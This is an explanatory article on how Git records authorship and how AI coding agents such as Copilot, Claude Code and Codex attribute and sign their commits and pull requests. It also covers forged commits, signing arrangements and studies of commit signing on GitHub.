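# Signing and attributing commits and pull requests written by AI agents

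## What does a version-control record say about who made a change?

Version control software saves successive states of a set of files and records who saved each one, when and why. Most programmers use a version control system called Git, which dates from 2005. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) report in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* that 96.65% of professional developers on the site Stack Overflow use it. Each saved state is called a *commit*. Teams usually keep a shared copy of their commits on a hosting platform such as GitHub. They propose new commits there through a *pull request*, which is a request to merge a set of commits into the project, with a page where reviewers can read and discuss them first.

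Many commits now come from *coding agents*, which are language models that use tools in a loop to edit files, run commands and, in some cases, commit the result. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, estimated that between 15 and 20% of GitHub projects had adopted such agents to some extent, most of them within 2025. Agents and the software around them mark their work in several ways, including account names, co-author lines, cryptographic signatures and links to a record of what the agent did. What these marks can prove depends largely on the record format that holds them, which is much older than the agents.

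### One commit, line by line

Suppose that Ana Ruiz maintains a small invoicing program which wrongly rejects 29 February as a date. She starts a coding agent on her laptop and types one sentence asking it to fix the bug. The agent reads the code, edits two files (the date parser and its tests), runs the tests, commits the result and opens a pull request. Git would store the commit as a short text like this one, in which the names and the long identifiers are invented:

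```
tree 7c1e0b52d9a64f3388be51c02f7d96ea14b3805f
parent e09b4d7716fa2c583d0e91ab64c7f5822b9ed310
author Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1796119200 +0100
committer Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1796119200 +0100

Accept 29 February in invoice dates

The parser rejected this date in leap years. All tests pass.

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
```

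The *tree* line identifies a snapshot of the whole project, not just the two edited files. According to Git's description of its data model, a commit that changes 2 files in a 1,000-file project stores new copies of those 2 files and points to the existing copies of the other 998.

The *parent* line identifies the commit that came before. A project's first commit has no parent, and a commit that merges two lines of work has at least two. Git computes the difference between a commit and its parent when someone asks to see it, rather than storing it, so the "change" that a reviewer reads is a comparison of two snapshots. The commit's snapshot is the same whether the agent produced that result on the first attempt or the tenth.

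The *author* is whoever wrote the change and the *committer* is whoever made the commit. They are usually the same person. In the Linux kernel they often differ, because contributors send changes by email and a smaller group commits them. The number after each address is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the time zone follows it. In this record, the time is 11:00 on 1 December 2026, in a zone one hour ahead of universal time.

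The message follows a blank line and is free text. Its last two lines are *trailers*, lines of the form "key: value" that software can pick out. Git looks for trailers in a block at the end of the message, after a blank line. Either every line in the block must have the right form, or at least a quarter must, including one of a kind that Git generates or the user has configured. Anyone can type a trailer, pass it to the commit command as an option, or have a hook (a script that Git runs at each commit) add it.

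The Co-authored-by trailer is a convention of this kind. Git has no built-in concept of a co-author, as scivision.dev's *Git trailer commit multiple authors* points out, but GitHub and GitLab read the line and display the extra name. GitHub also writes some of these lines itself. When a maintainer uses a *squash merge*, which replaces all of a pull request's commits with a single new one, GitHub lists each original commit's author as a co-author of the new commit.

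### Names, dates and profile links

Git does not check the author and committer lines against anything. As its manual for the commit command describes, Git looks for a name and email address first in environment variables (settings that a program inherits from whatever started it), then in the user's configuration, and finally in the computer's user name and host name. It removes angle brackets and line breaks and accepts any other text. The name has no effect on authentication, according to the manual. The `--author` and `--date` options override the author and author date for a single commit, and `--date` accepts relative dates such as "yesterday".

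When an agent runs the commit command on Ana's laptop, Git uses Ana's configuration and puts her name on both the author and committer lines, unless the agent or the software around it sets something else. Without the co-author trailer, the commit would look as if she had typed the fix herself. She could also write the fix by hand and enter the agent's name as author.

GitHub chooses the picture and profile link it shows next to an author's name using free text in the commit, so they are no better evidence of who made the change than that text. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, the platform compares the email address in the commit with the addresses on its accounts and links the commit to the account that matches. The link does not give that account access to the repository. Co-author lines work in much the same way. According to GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors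 or on behalf of an organization*, a commit counts as a co-author's contribution only if the address in the trailer belongs to the co-author's account.

In a test by Holtgrave and colleagues, one of them pushed (uploaded) a commit under the address of Dependabot, GitHub's automated account for updating software dependencies, and GitHub displayed it just like a real Dependabot commit. GitHub does not notify account holders when someone else pushes commits under their address. At the time of the study, users could also add an unclaimed address to their account without proving that it was theirs, and GitHub would then credit them with the old commits that carried it. About 3 million of the 25.9 million commits that the team examined linked to no account.

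Attackers use the same gap. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines each field of a forged commit from January 2026. The forger entered the name and email address of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of Vercel, and a message that imitated a routine bug fix, including a pull request number. GitHub's lookup then linked the commit to Rauch's real profile. The page's web address placed the commit in actions/checkout, a project that had never merged it. GitHub shares stored commits between a project and its forks (the copies that other accounts make), so a commit from a fork can also be viewed under the original project's address. The forger could freely choose every field in the record except the commit's identifier.

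GitHub authenticates one role, the *pusher*, which is the account that uploads commits to the platform. It reasonably doesn't credit every commit to that account, since people often push commits that others wrote. Holtgrave and colleagues collected 437,211 pushed commits from the spring and summer of 2024 and found that the same account was author, committer and pusher for only 30.1% of them. In 85.9% of the 7,546 projects behind those commits, at least one push came from an account other than the author's or committer's. Much of this is ordinary code review, mirroring and automation, so a mismatch between the roles is weak evidence of forgery. The pusher's identity is also easy to lose because it isn't stored in the commit. The researchers had to get it from a GitHub activity feed that goes back only 90 days and 300 events per project.

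Some accounts that push commits are *bot accounts*, which belong to software rather than a person. Official ones on GitHub carry the suffix `[bot]`, as in dependabot[bot], while others are recognisable only by a name like intellij-monorepo-bot. If Ana's agent worked through a bot account, GitHub would have checked that account's credentials when the agent pushed the commit and opened the pull request. If the agent used Ana's login, both actions would appear under her account. A bot's name on an author line is only text, which anyone can enter without the bot account's credentials.

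### Commit hashes

The long strings on the tree and parent lines are *digests*, also called hashes. A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if any part of the data changes. Git uses a function called SHA-1, whose output is 160 bits, written as 40 characters. For a commit the calculation is:

```
commit ID = SHA-1( "commit " + size in bytes + zero byte + contents )
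```

The contents are all the text printed above. Git's online textbook does the same calculation for a stored file containing only "what is up, doc?". The text is 16 bytes long, so Git puts "blob 16" and a zero byte in front of it (*blob* is Git's word for the contents of a file) and gets a digest that begins with bd9dbf5a. allvpv's *Git's hidden simplicity* gives the few commands needed to try this on your own commit.

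The digests are nested. If someone deletes one test from Ana's test file, the file's digest changes. The tree lists that digest, so the tree's digest changes too, and so does the commit's. Every later commit contains its parent's identifier, so those identifiers also change. Scott Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, writes in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* (2026) that hashing the latest commit in effect hashes every file and commit before it. Anyone who has kept a commit's identifier can therefore detect an alteration anywhere in the history behind it.

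That protection helps only people who kept the identifier. A commit never changes, but Git can move a branch (a name for the latest commit in a line of work) to a different commit. Ana could "amend" the agent's commit to remove the co-author trailer. Git would then create a new commit with the same parent and a new identifier, and move the branch to it. It might eventually delete the old commit. Git records such moves in a log that stays on her laptop.

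Computing a digest also requires no secret. Anyone who enters the same tree, parent, names, dates and message will get the same identifier, so it can show what was committed but not who committed it.

SHA-1 has a known weakness. Researchers published collision attacks in 2017 and 2020, which construct two different files with the same digest, and Chacon estimates that an attack today costs some tens of thousands of dollars. The attacker has to prepare both files in advance, get the harmless one accepted and swap in the other later. A signature on the harmless version would then seem to cover the harmful one. Git plans to make a stronger function, SHA-256, the default for new repositories from version 3.0, but Chacon considers the danger remote and this remedy far too expensive. Git 3.0 is not out yet. On 2 December, Nesbitt (2026) listed a first preview of version 2.98, the third-to-last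 release before 3.0, in *This Week in Source Control*. For most purposes, an unchanged commit identifier is still good evidence of unchanged content.

### Signing and signing off

Making a cryptographic signature requires a secret private key, which only the signer should have. The signer publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the data being signed. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. To sign a commit, Git passes the commit's text to an external signing program and stores the resulting signature in the commit as an extra header, `gpgsig`, above the message.

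The signature covers the author line, the dates and the trailers, but it shows only that the holder of a certain key signed exactly that text. A validly signed author line can still be false, and the signature doesn't establish whose key it is. In the sample output in Git's documentation, the words "Good signature" come just before a warning that nothing indicates the signature belongs to its supposed owner. With agents, it matters a great deal who holds the key. In the data of Holtgrave and colleagues, 95.4% of users had never signed a commit.

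Newcomers often confuse signing a commit with *signing off* on it, and the commands differ only in capitalization: `git commit -S` signs, while `git commit -s` signs off. A sign-off is the plain-text trailer in the last line of Ana's commit, and it involves no key. Its meaning depends on the project, but it often certifies that the committer has the right to submit the work. An agent that can run Git can add the line as easily as Ana can. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* warns that signing and signing off are different. Specialists make mistakes about sign-offs too. Holtgrave and colleagues describe Signed-off-by as the line that indicates further authors, which is the purpose of Co-authored-by. Git has a setting that signs every commit automatically, but according to the manual it will never have one that signs off by default, presumably because a sign-off should be a deliberate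 act.

### Model, harness, run and log

"The agent wrote it" can mean several things, because an agent has two main parts. The *model* only produces text. The *harness* is the ordinary software around it. In the loop that Robbes and colleagues describe, the harness sends the model the task and checks the reply for tool requests. It carries out those requests, asking the user first where the settings require it, then adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model's reply indicates that the task is complete. A *run*, or session, is one stretch of work from the first prompt to the last action, and its stored record is the *session log*. Ana's log would hold her one-sentence request, the code the model read, both edits, the test command and its output, and the commit command.

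Each mark on her commit and pull request has its own possible writers:

| Mark | Who or what can write it | Check at the time of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, parent and commit identifiers | Git, from the files and the history | Git computes the digests |
| Author, committer and dates | Ana's settings, the harness, or the model through the command it requests | None |
| Message and trailers | The model, the harness, a hook or Ana | None |
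| Signature | A signing program, for anyone who can use the key | Possession of the key |
| Account that pushed or opened the pull request | The platform | Login |
| Profile link | The platform, from the email address | A matching address on some account |
| Session log | The harness | Git has no field for it |

The model wrote the sentence "All tests pass" in Ana's commit. The test output that would confirm or refute it for a reviewer is in the session log, but none of the fields that Git requires in a commit refers to a log or a run. Some tools add a link to the log in the commit message, and that link is also free text.

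A mark on Ana's commit might establish any of four things, and establishing one of them does not settle the others:

1. Which account acted, for instance whether Ana's own account or a bot account pushed the commit and opened the pull request.
2. Whether the content is unchanged, so that the two files a reviewer reads are the ones that the agent committed.
3. Which run produced it, out of perhaps dozens that Ana started that week.
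4. What happened in that run: what she asked for, what the model read along the way, and whether the tests had in fact passed when it wrote that they did.

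## How do coding agents mark the commits and pull requests they make?

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent puts its own name on the author line and names the human in a trailer. Anthropic's Claude Code puts the human on the author line and names itself in a trailer. OpenAI's Codex has mostly left only the human's name, on the author line. Some agents also have their own platform account. Many of these marks depend on settings, so the same agent can mark its work quite differently in two projects.

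### The agent as author

Copilot cloud agent, which GitHub still called Copilot coding agent in March 2026, works in the background on GitHub's servers. A person gives it a task, and it edits the code in a temporary environment, runs the tests and pushes commits. Every commit it makes names Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task only in a co-author trailer, which is where Ana would appear if she had given it the leap-year bug. This is meant to make it easier to see which code the agent generated and who started the task, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

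The commit doesn't come from Ana's computer, so her Git configuration doesn't affect it. GitHub also signs these commits and adds a link to the session log. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the guide to running and inspecting such tasks, describes all of these marks but no setting to turn them off. Someone with permission to rewrite the branch could still replace the commit with one without the marks.

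On a Copilot commit, the co-author line names the person who started the task, whereas it normally means that both programmers worked on the change. The person named on the leap-year fix typed one sentence and may not have read the result yet.

The name Copilot in the author line doesn't identify the model either, because Copilot can run models from more than one company. *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026), Microsoft's release notes for a version of its code editor, gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an example of a model that Copilot's command-line tool might select.

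### The agent as co-author

Claude Code usually runs on the developer's own computer, so the author line names the developer and the agent's name goes into a trailer. In the settings reference that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code, the default for a commit made with the model Claude Sonnet 5 is:

```
Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Claude Code adds the line "Generated with Claude Code" to pull request descriptions. The line links to the product's web page, not to information about the run. If the session runs in Anthropic's cloud or the user controls it remotely, Claude Code also adds a link to the session by default.

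The trailer names the model in use at the moment of the commit. If Ana did the work with one Claude model and switched to another just before committing, the trailer would name only the second. If a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) makes the commit, the trailer names the subagent's model. Claude Code can also run models from other companies. When it can't match a model to any of Anthropic's, it writes "Claude Code", the name of the harness, in place of a model name. The trailer then carries an Anthropic address and doesn't identify the model that wrote the change.

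The model writes the trailer, although Anthropic describes it as something that Claude Code adds. The harness puts its commit instructions in the description of the tool the model uses to run shell commands. The model then writes a commit command whose message ends in the trailer. When the harness runs that command, Git takes the author's name from Ana's configuration. Neither Git nor the harness compares the author's name or the name in the trailer with the edits.

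By default, Claude Code adds the trailer when it makes a commit, regardless of who wrote the code. If Claude Code edits both of Ana's files but she types the commit command herself, the model doesn't write the commit message, so nothing in the commit shows that it was involved. If she writes the fix by hand and asks the agent only to commit it, the default trailer lists Claude as a co-author of code it didn't write.

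Users can easily remove the marks through the settings file, where the `attribution` entry has separate keys for the commit trailer, the pull request text and the session link. They can replace either text or set it to an empty string, and can switch off the link. Setting the whole entry to `false` hides all three, but only from version 2.1.281 onwards. Earlier versions reject that value and skip the entire settings file. If a team shares one file, a colleague with an older version could get the default trailer back and lose every other setting in the file.

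Ana can also tell the agent what attribution she wants. Claude Code instructs the model to follow the user's own attribution rules, for instance in a CLAUDE.md file (a project's standing instructions to the agent), over the default lines. The exception is a line set in an organisation's managed settings, which administrators deploy to their users' machines. Even then, the line is only an instruction to the model and does not prevent Ana from amending the commit afterwards.

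### The human alone

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a command-line version that also runs on the developer's computer and commits under the developer's name. Whether it adds anything else has depended on a feature called `codex_git_commit`, which OpenAI's *Config basics* lists as experimental and off by default. With the feature on, Codex would add this trailer:

```
Co-authored-by: Codex <noreply@openai.com>
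```

OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives that default and explains that users can override it with the `commit_attribution` key or disable it with an empty string. The key has no effect while the feature is off.

Sources disagree on whether Codex adds the trailer by default. Vaughan writes in a personal blog post, *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, that the trailer is present unless the user disables it. The confusion may come from OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, where the entry for `commit_attribution` mentions disabling "automatic attribution" but not that the feature must first be turned on. The other evidence fits OpenAI's description of the feature as off by default. A user of OpenAI's forum who was analysing AI-assisted commits found no mark on the ones from Codex, and asked about it in *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?* The current behaviour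 is uncertain, though, because OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese edition of the sample configuration with newer settings in it, contains neither `commit_attribution` nor `codex_git_commit`. OpenAI may have removed the trailer, renamed its settings or changed how it works.

According to Vaughan, OpenAI's developers first tried adding the trailer with a hook that edited the message file at each commit. The version they merged on 17 February 2026 instead put the instruction in the model's prompt, much as Claude Code does. Vaughan judges that models follow it reliably but not always. The trailer's text was fixed, so a team that included a model's name had to update the setting whenever it changed models.

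According to Vaughan, as of March 2026 the file administrators use to enforce Codex policies had no setting for attribution. A team could put the setting in a configuration file in the repository, but Codex reads that file only if the user has marked the project as trusted. Vaughan recommends a hook as a backstop for regulated companies, and gives a short script that adds the Codex trailer to every commit message that lacks it. The script would credit Codex even with commits that people wrote entirely by hand, and Vaughan acknowledges that it is blunt. It also inserts a blank line before the trailer. If a message already ends with Ana's sign-off, that line would push the sign-off out of the block at the end where Git looks for trailers.

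Environment variables can mark an agent's commits without relying on the model to do it. Tietze (2026), in *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail*, sets four of them in the Codex configuration so that the author and committer are both named Codex, with the email address `codex@openai.com`. The harness passes these values to every command it runs, and they take priority over the user's Git configuration. The agent's commits therefore name Codex as both author and committer, while commits the user makes in their own terminal still name the user. Tietze uses the same method for Claude Code. It suits teams whose agents make many small commits, because a reviewer can separate the agent's steps from a colleague's corrections.

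The drawback is that the commit no longer names Ana. Her name appears only in the platform's record of who pushed, whereas Copilot's scheme keeps the human as co-author. The address also differs from the one in OpenAI's trailer, so searching the history for one address would miss commits that use the other.

When a commit has no trailer and its author line is unchanged, the remaining clues are on the pull request. OpenAI's *Codex app settings* describes options to standardise branch names and to set the prompts Codex uses to write commit messages and pull request descriptions. Vaughan suggests putting a session identifier in the branch name. However, a branch name isn't part of the commit, so someone who later reads only the commit history, perhaps on another platform, may never see it.

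### Bot accounts

An agent can also act through its own platform account. The forum user who found no identifying mark on Codex's commits could recognise commits by Copilot and by Devin, Cognition's agent, from the author name or email address. Codex also has a GitHub account, which Vaughan says is named `chatgpt-codex-connector[bot]`.

GitHub checks the login behind a bot's push or pull request, but not the bot's name in the commit. Vaughan reports that the email address in Codex's default co-author line belongs to the Codex account on GitHub, so the line gets that account's picture and profile. Anyone who put the same address in a co-author line would get the same picture.

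A bot account shows which account acted more clearly than any of the marks above, but it doesn't identify the person who requested the work. Dozens of people in a company may start tasks that all appear under one bot's name. Copilot's co-author trailer names whoever started the task. Without something like it, a reviewer who wants to ask why the agent changed the date parser would have to search the pull request for a person to ask.

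The documented arrangements compare as follows. The entries for Codex describe the version in which OpenAI listed the attribution feature.

| Arrangement | Author line | Other marks in the commit or pull request | What writes them | How to change or remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | Human as co-author, log link, signature | GitHub's service | No setting in GitHub's guide; someone can rewrite the commit |
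| Claude Code, default | The user | Trailer with the model's name, line in the pull request | The model, on the harness's instructions | Settings, standing instructions or managed settings |
| Codex, default | The user | No trailer | Nothing | Turn on the attribution feature |
| Codex, attribution on | The user | Trailer with the name Codex | The model, on the harness's instructions | `commit_attribution` |
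| Codex with Tietze's variables | Codex | Codex as committer | Git, from values the harness supplies | Edit the configuration |

### How VS Code credited Copilot with other people's work

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, lets developers commit from a panel in the editor, where it can add a Copilot trailer without relying on a model to write one. In principle, this should fix the weakness of Claude Code's approach. Because the editor handles both the AI's edits and the human's commit, it could mark a commit that contains generated code even when a person makes the commit. The accuracy of these marks depends on how well the editor detects AI involvement.

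According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git*, Microsoft introduced the `git.addAICoAuthor` setting in VS Code 1.110, which GitHub (2026) announced on 6 March. It was off by default. In April a Microsoft product manager proposed changing the default from `off` to `all`. It's FOSS reports that Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team merged the change on 16 April, with no release note or other notice to users. Under `all`, any use of AI counted, including inline completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types. The new default reached users in version 1.117, and version 1.118 narrowed it to `chatAndAgent`.

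Developers then found `Co-authored-by: Copilot` on commits they had written alone. Some got the trailer even though they had set `chat.disableAIFeatures`, which is meant to turn off the editor's AI features. VS Code added the line after they had finished the message and never showed it in the editor's message box, so they couldn't catch it before committing. One developer discarded Copilot's generated commit message and wrote a new one, but the commit history still listed Copilot as co-author.

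Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who wanted no such trailers at all. The developer pointed out that the line could make someone appear to be using an AI tool that their employer had not approved. Removing the trailer afterwards is awkward once other people have copies of the commits, because removing it changes the commits' identifiers.

Vasyura apologised on the forum Hacker News for having approved the change without enough scrutiny. He denied any ill intent, writing that some customers expect this kind of attribution and that many similar tools add it. He also conceded that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI", as quoted in TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. The team corrected the detection and returned the default to `off` for version 1.119. Microsoft's release notes for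 that version, dated 6 May 2026, don't mention the setting, so users who relied on release notes would not have learned of the change or its reversal.

TechRadar found critics who objected to the word "bug" because Microsoft had deliberately turned attribution on by default for everyone. They have a point, but the credit on commits made with AI disabled was a detection error. Fixing only that error would have left many developers with a trailer they had not chosen.

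A co-author line can thus appear on work the agent did not do or be missing from work it did. In April, VS Code added Copilot's name to work that Copilot had not touched. With the setting back at `off`, a developer can accept many pages of Copilot's suggestions and commit them from the same panel without the commit naming Copilot. Turning attribution on by default reduces missing credits but, if detection is poor, increases false ones.

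### Participant or tool?

The complaints about VS Code also involved a disagreement about whether an AI system should be listed as an author at all. In the FreeBSD forum thread *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, one participant asked why anyone who objects to the tag would use an AI-powered editor, and wondered whether some users had been hiding their use of AI. Another asked whether the AI was really writing code or only setting up project templates, a distinction that matters because the same trailer would cover both.

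People who want the agent named mostly argue that it helps whoever reads the history later. Vaughan gives three uses: a company can show an auditor where it used AI, a team can require two human approvals for changes that carry Codex's name, and a developer tracing a bug can find the commits that came from agent sessions. Another argument for naming background agents is accuracy. If Ana sends one sentence to a cloud service and gets back a finished pull request, listing only her as the author misstates who wrote the code.

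A rule that requires extra approvals for marked changes works only if people leave the trailer in place. Vaughan notes that an individual engineer can switch the trailer off, and the extra approvals give engineers a reason to do so.

The opposing view is that an agent is a tool, like a compiler or a formatter, and that programmers don't list their tools as authors. An author is someone colleagues can question about a change and hold to the answer. A model can explain a change when asked, but it can't take responsibility for it, and putting its name on the author line may obscure who does. A co-author trailer both records the agent's use and credits the product, since GitHub displays the product beside the people who worked on the project.

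Comparing an agent to a compiler works well for small suggestions but poorly for long runs. A formatter given the same file and settings will produce the same output again, so recording its use adds little. An agent chooses what to read and which fix to attempt, and a second run from the same prompt may end in different code. This doesn't prove that the agent is an author, but even if it is only a tool, it can still need a label. Programs that generate source files often put their name and version at the top of the file, and nobody takes that as a claim to authorship.

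Much of the disagreement comes from using one field for both disclosure and credit. Some developers want to know which software was involved, while those who object to the `Co-authored-by` trailer mostly object to giving the software credit. The trailer can't do one without the other, so the Linux kernel project separates them with its own tag, `Assisted-by`. Even a better label doesn't show how much of a change the AI wrote. VS Code's `all` setting added the same line whether a developer had accepted one completion or Copilot had written the whole change.

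## What does a signature on an agent's commit prove?

Making a valid signature requires a private key, so a signature is stronger evidence than the names in a commit, which anyone can type. How much it proves depends on which text it covers and who could have used the key.

### Which lines the signature covers

If Ana had turned on automatic signing before her agent fixed the leap-year bug, Git would have stored the commit like this, with the signature shortened:

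```
tree 7c1e0b52d9a64f3388be51c02f7d96ea14b3805f
parent e09b4d7716fa2c583d0e91ab64c7f5822b9ed310
author Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1796119200 +0100
committer Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1796119200 +0100
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 (several lines of encoded signature)
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Accept 29 February in invoice dates

The parser rejected this date in leap years. All tests pass.

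Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
```

Git checks the signature by removing the `gpgsig` header and comparing the signature with all the remaining text, as iter.ca's *Malleating Git commit signatures* explains. The signature therefore covers the names, the dates and the whole message. It also covers every file in the project and its earlier history, because the tree and parent lines contain digests of them.

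This protection depends on the checking program handling the commit correctly. iter.ca describes a past flaw in GitLab, another hosting platform. When GitLab checked a commit, it removed the signature and any headers after it. An attacker could add an author line after the signature in someone else's signed commit, and GitLab would still accept the signature.

The signature doesn't cover anything stored outside the commit, including the branch name, the pull request's description, the pusher's identity and the session log. Copilot's commits have an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer, which GitHub describes as a permanent link to the full session logs. The signature protects the text of that link, but it would remain valid if the log changed or disappeared, because the trailer contains the log's address and not a digest of its contents. The signature also covers the commit message, but it doesn't prove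 that a statement there, such as "All tests pass", is true.

### Who can make the key sign?

To sign with her own key, Ana keeps the private key on her laptop and uploads the public key to GitHub. GitHub then labels a commit "Verified" if its signature passes the check and "Unverified" if it doesn't. By default, an unsigned commit has no label.

An agent on Ana's laptop runs Git with her settings. If Git signs automatically and her key is unlocked, the agent's commit gets her signature even if she has never seen the change. If her key needs a passphrase or a touch on a hardware device for each signature, she has to take part, but she could still approve a commit without reading it. In either case, the signature looks the same as one on a commit she wrote herself.

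Naming the agent as the committer, as Tietze's settings do, can also make the check fail. Holtgrave and colleagues found that GitHub rejects some signatures because the committer's address doesn't belong to an account or doesn't match the key. GitHub would therefore probably mark a commit "Unverified" if it named Codex as the committer but was signed with Ana's key. Ana could avoid this by naming Codex only as the author and keeping herself as the committer.

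With *platform signing*, the hosting platform holds the key. GitHub signs the commits it creates when people edit files on its website, and when programs create commits through an interface announced in GitHub's *A simpler API for authoring commits* (2021). According to the documentation for *commit-headless*, a tool that uses this interface, the commits are signed and verified whatever type of access token the program uses to act for an account. An agent whose token lets it write to a project can therefore obtain GitHub's signature without a signing key of its own. On the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, an administrator sets up the platform's key and can turn signing off, according to GitHub's *About web commit signing*.

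With Gitsign, a tool from the Sigstore project, developers log in instead of keeping a long-lived key. They receive a short-lived certificate that links a new key to their identity. Gitsign also records the commit's identifier in Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but no changes. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) describes how this record lets people check the commit after the certificate expires.

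This leaves no permanent key to steal, but anyone who can use the login can get a new certificate. An automated job logs in with an identity issued by the platform, and any code running inside the job can use that identity. A worm that spread through JavaScript packages in August 2026 contained code for obtaining Sigstore signatures from such jobs, according to Aguirre's *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* (2026).

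| Arrangement | Where the private key is | Who can get a signature | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's key | The developer's computer or a hardware device | Any person or program that can use the unlocked key | Someone or something used that developer's key |
| Platform signing | The platform's servers | Anyone with a login or token that allows commits | The platform created the commit for an account it had authenticated |
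| Gitsign | Wherever the signing happens, for a short time | Anyone who can use the login or the job's identity | Someone or something signed with that identity |

### Copilot's signed commits

In June 2025, Copilot's background agent didn't sign its commits. In the blog post *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* (2025), a developer whose organisation required signed commits describes having to turn that rule off before accepting the agent's pull request. The developer also copied the name and email address from a Copilot commit into a new commit, which GitHub displayed as Copilot's work. The post points to the fake's missing "Verified" badge, but the agent's real commits had no badge either, so its absence didn't show which commit was fake.

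On 3 April 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* that the agent now signs every commit it makes. This lets it work in repositories that require signed commits, which it previously couldn't do. Signing also makes it easier to spot someone else's commit under Copilot's name, because a new commit from the real agent should have a badge. The badge helps only with commits that were made after the change and haven't been rewritten.

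GitHub doesn't name the key in the announcement, but it is almost certainly one of GitHub's own. GitHub verifies a bot's commit only if the request comes from the authenticated bot and includes no custom author, committer or signature information, which suggests that GitHub makes the signature itself. Devsy's *sign_commit* (2026), which documents a tool that commits through a GitHub app, describes GitHub signing the commit, listing its own `web-flow` account as the committer and naming the app's bot account as the author. The software vendor Tenki writes on its blog that GitHub signs Copilot's commits with its own key, but this is weaker evidence than GitHub's documentation.

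In an earlier announcement that signing was on by default for all bots, GitHub's Hutchings described a signature as a way for a bot to vouch that it wrote a commit. But if GitHub holds the key, GitHub is vouching for the bot that it wrote the commit.

In the April announcement, GitHub claims that the badge gives confidence that the commit was "genuinely made by the agent" and that nobody has tampered with it. The signature supports the claim about tampering for everything inside the commit. Readers have to trust that GitHub's servers confirmed the agent made the commit before signing it.

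Those checks have failed before. *Forging signed commits on GitHub* describes a flaw, since fixed, in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment. Before signing a commit, GitHub checked that its author matched the logged-in user. An attacker could write an unusual commit that made this check read a different author line from the one Git used. GitHub would then put its genuine signature on a commit in anyone's name, without the attacker having to steal the key.

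Even when the agent did make a commit, the badge doesn't show who directed it. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent responds only to users with write permission and pushes only to branches whose names start with `copilot/`. Any of those users can therefore cause Copilot to make a signed commit. Text the agent reads during the task, such as a stranger's bug report, may also influence the result. A separate safeguard prevents the person who requested the pull request from approving it. Tenki warns that teams already confuse "signed" with "safe".

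Agents from other companies can't use GitHub's internal systems in the same way. In *Codex Web creates empty branches in repositories with required signed commits*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports setting up signing in the online version of Codex. Codex could then make signed commits in its own environment, but the branches it created on GitHub stayed empty if the repository required signatures. This is a single report, and the cause is unclear.

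### Most signatures come from the platform

GitHub was already making most of the commit signatures on its site before Copilot began signing. In *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026) sampled accounts from the platform's whole history and collected 16.1 million public commits by 71,694 developers. About 24% of the commits were signed. Of the signed commits, 82.69% came from GitHub's web interface, where GitHub signs automatically. Only 5.24% of commits made outside the web interface were signed. Among developers with at least one signed commit, 94.29% had signed only through the website.

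The team counted a commit as a web commit if its committer was `web-flow`. GitHub also lists `web-flow` as the committer when an app creates a commit through the interface that Devsy describes, so some of the "web" commits may have come from programs rather than people using a browser.

The earlier study by Holtgrave and colleagues found a similar pattern in widely used projects. GitHub's own account had made about 2.96 million of the 4.06 million signatures in the sample (73%). That study sampled projects and the later one sampled accounts, so GitHub's large share is unlikely to be due to either sampling method.

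Developers who sign with their own keys do so irregularly. Shittu and colleagues found that the median developer in this group signed 22% of their commits made outside GitHub's website, and that 42% had stopped signing but kept committing. Only 265 developers signed every such commit, and half of them had made 11 or fewer. An unsigned commit in a developer's name is therefore weak evidence of forgery, since most developers who can sign often don't. About one in eight signatures made outside the website failed GitHub's check, usually because GitHub had no record of the key.

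Shittu and colleagues also found 9,963 commits by bots, none of them signed, which seems to conflict with GitHub's policy of signing for bots. Their study is a poor guide to bot commits, however, because few of the accounts they sampled belonged to bots and they gathered most of their data before Copilot began signing.

Shittu and colleagues argue that platform signatures add no protection beyond the account's login, because a thief who has the login can get GitHub to sign. That thief would not have access to a key on the developer's own computer. The researchers therefore suggest replacing the single badge with separate labels for commits signed by the platform and commits signed by developers. GitHub could do this without new cryptography, since its data already distinguishes the two.

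A split badge would stop readers from mistaking GitHub's signature for Ana's, but it wouldn't show whether Ana or her agent had used Ana's key. The case for keeping keys on developers' computers also depends on the attacker not having access to those computers. Malware on Ana's laptop might be able to use both her login and her unlocked key.

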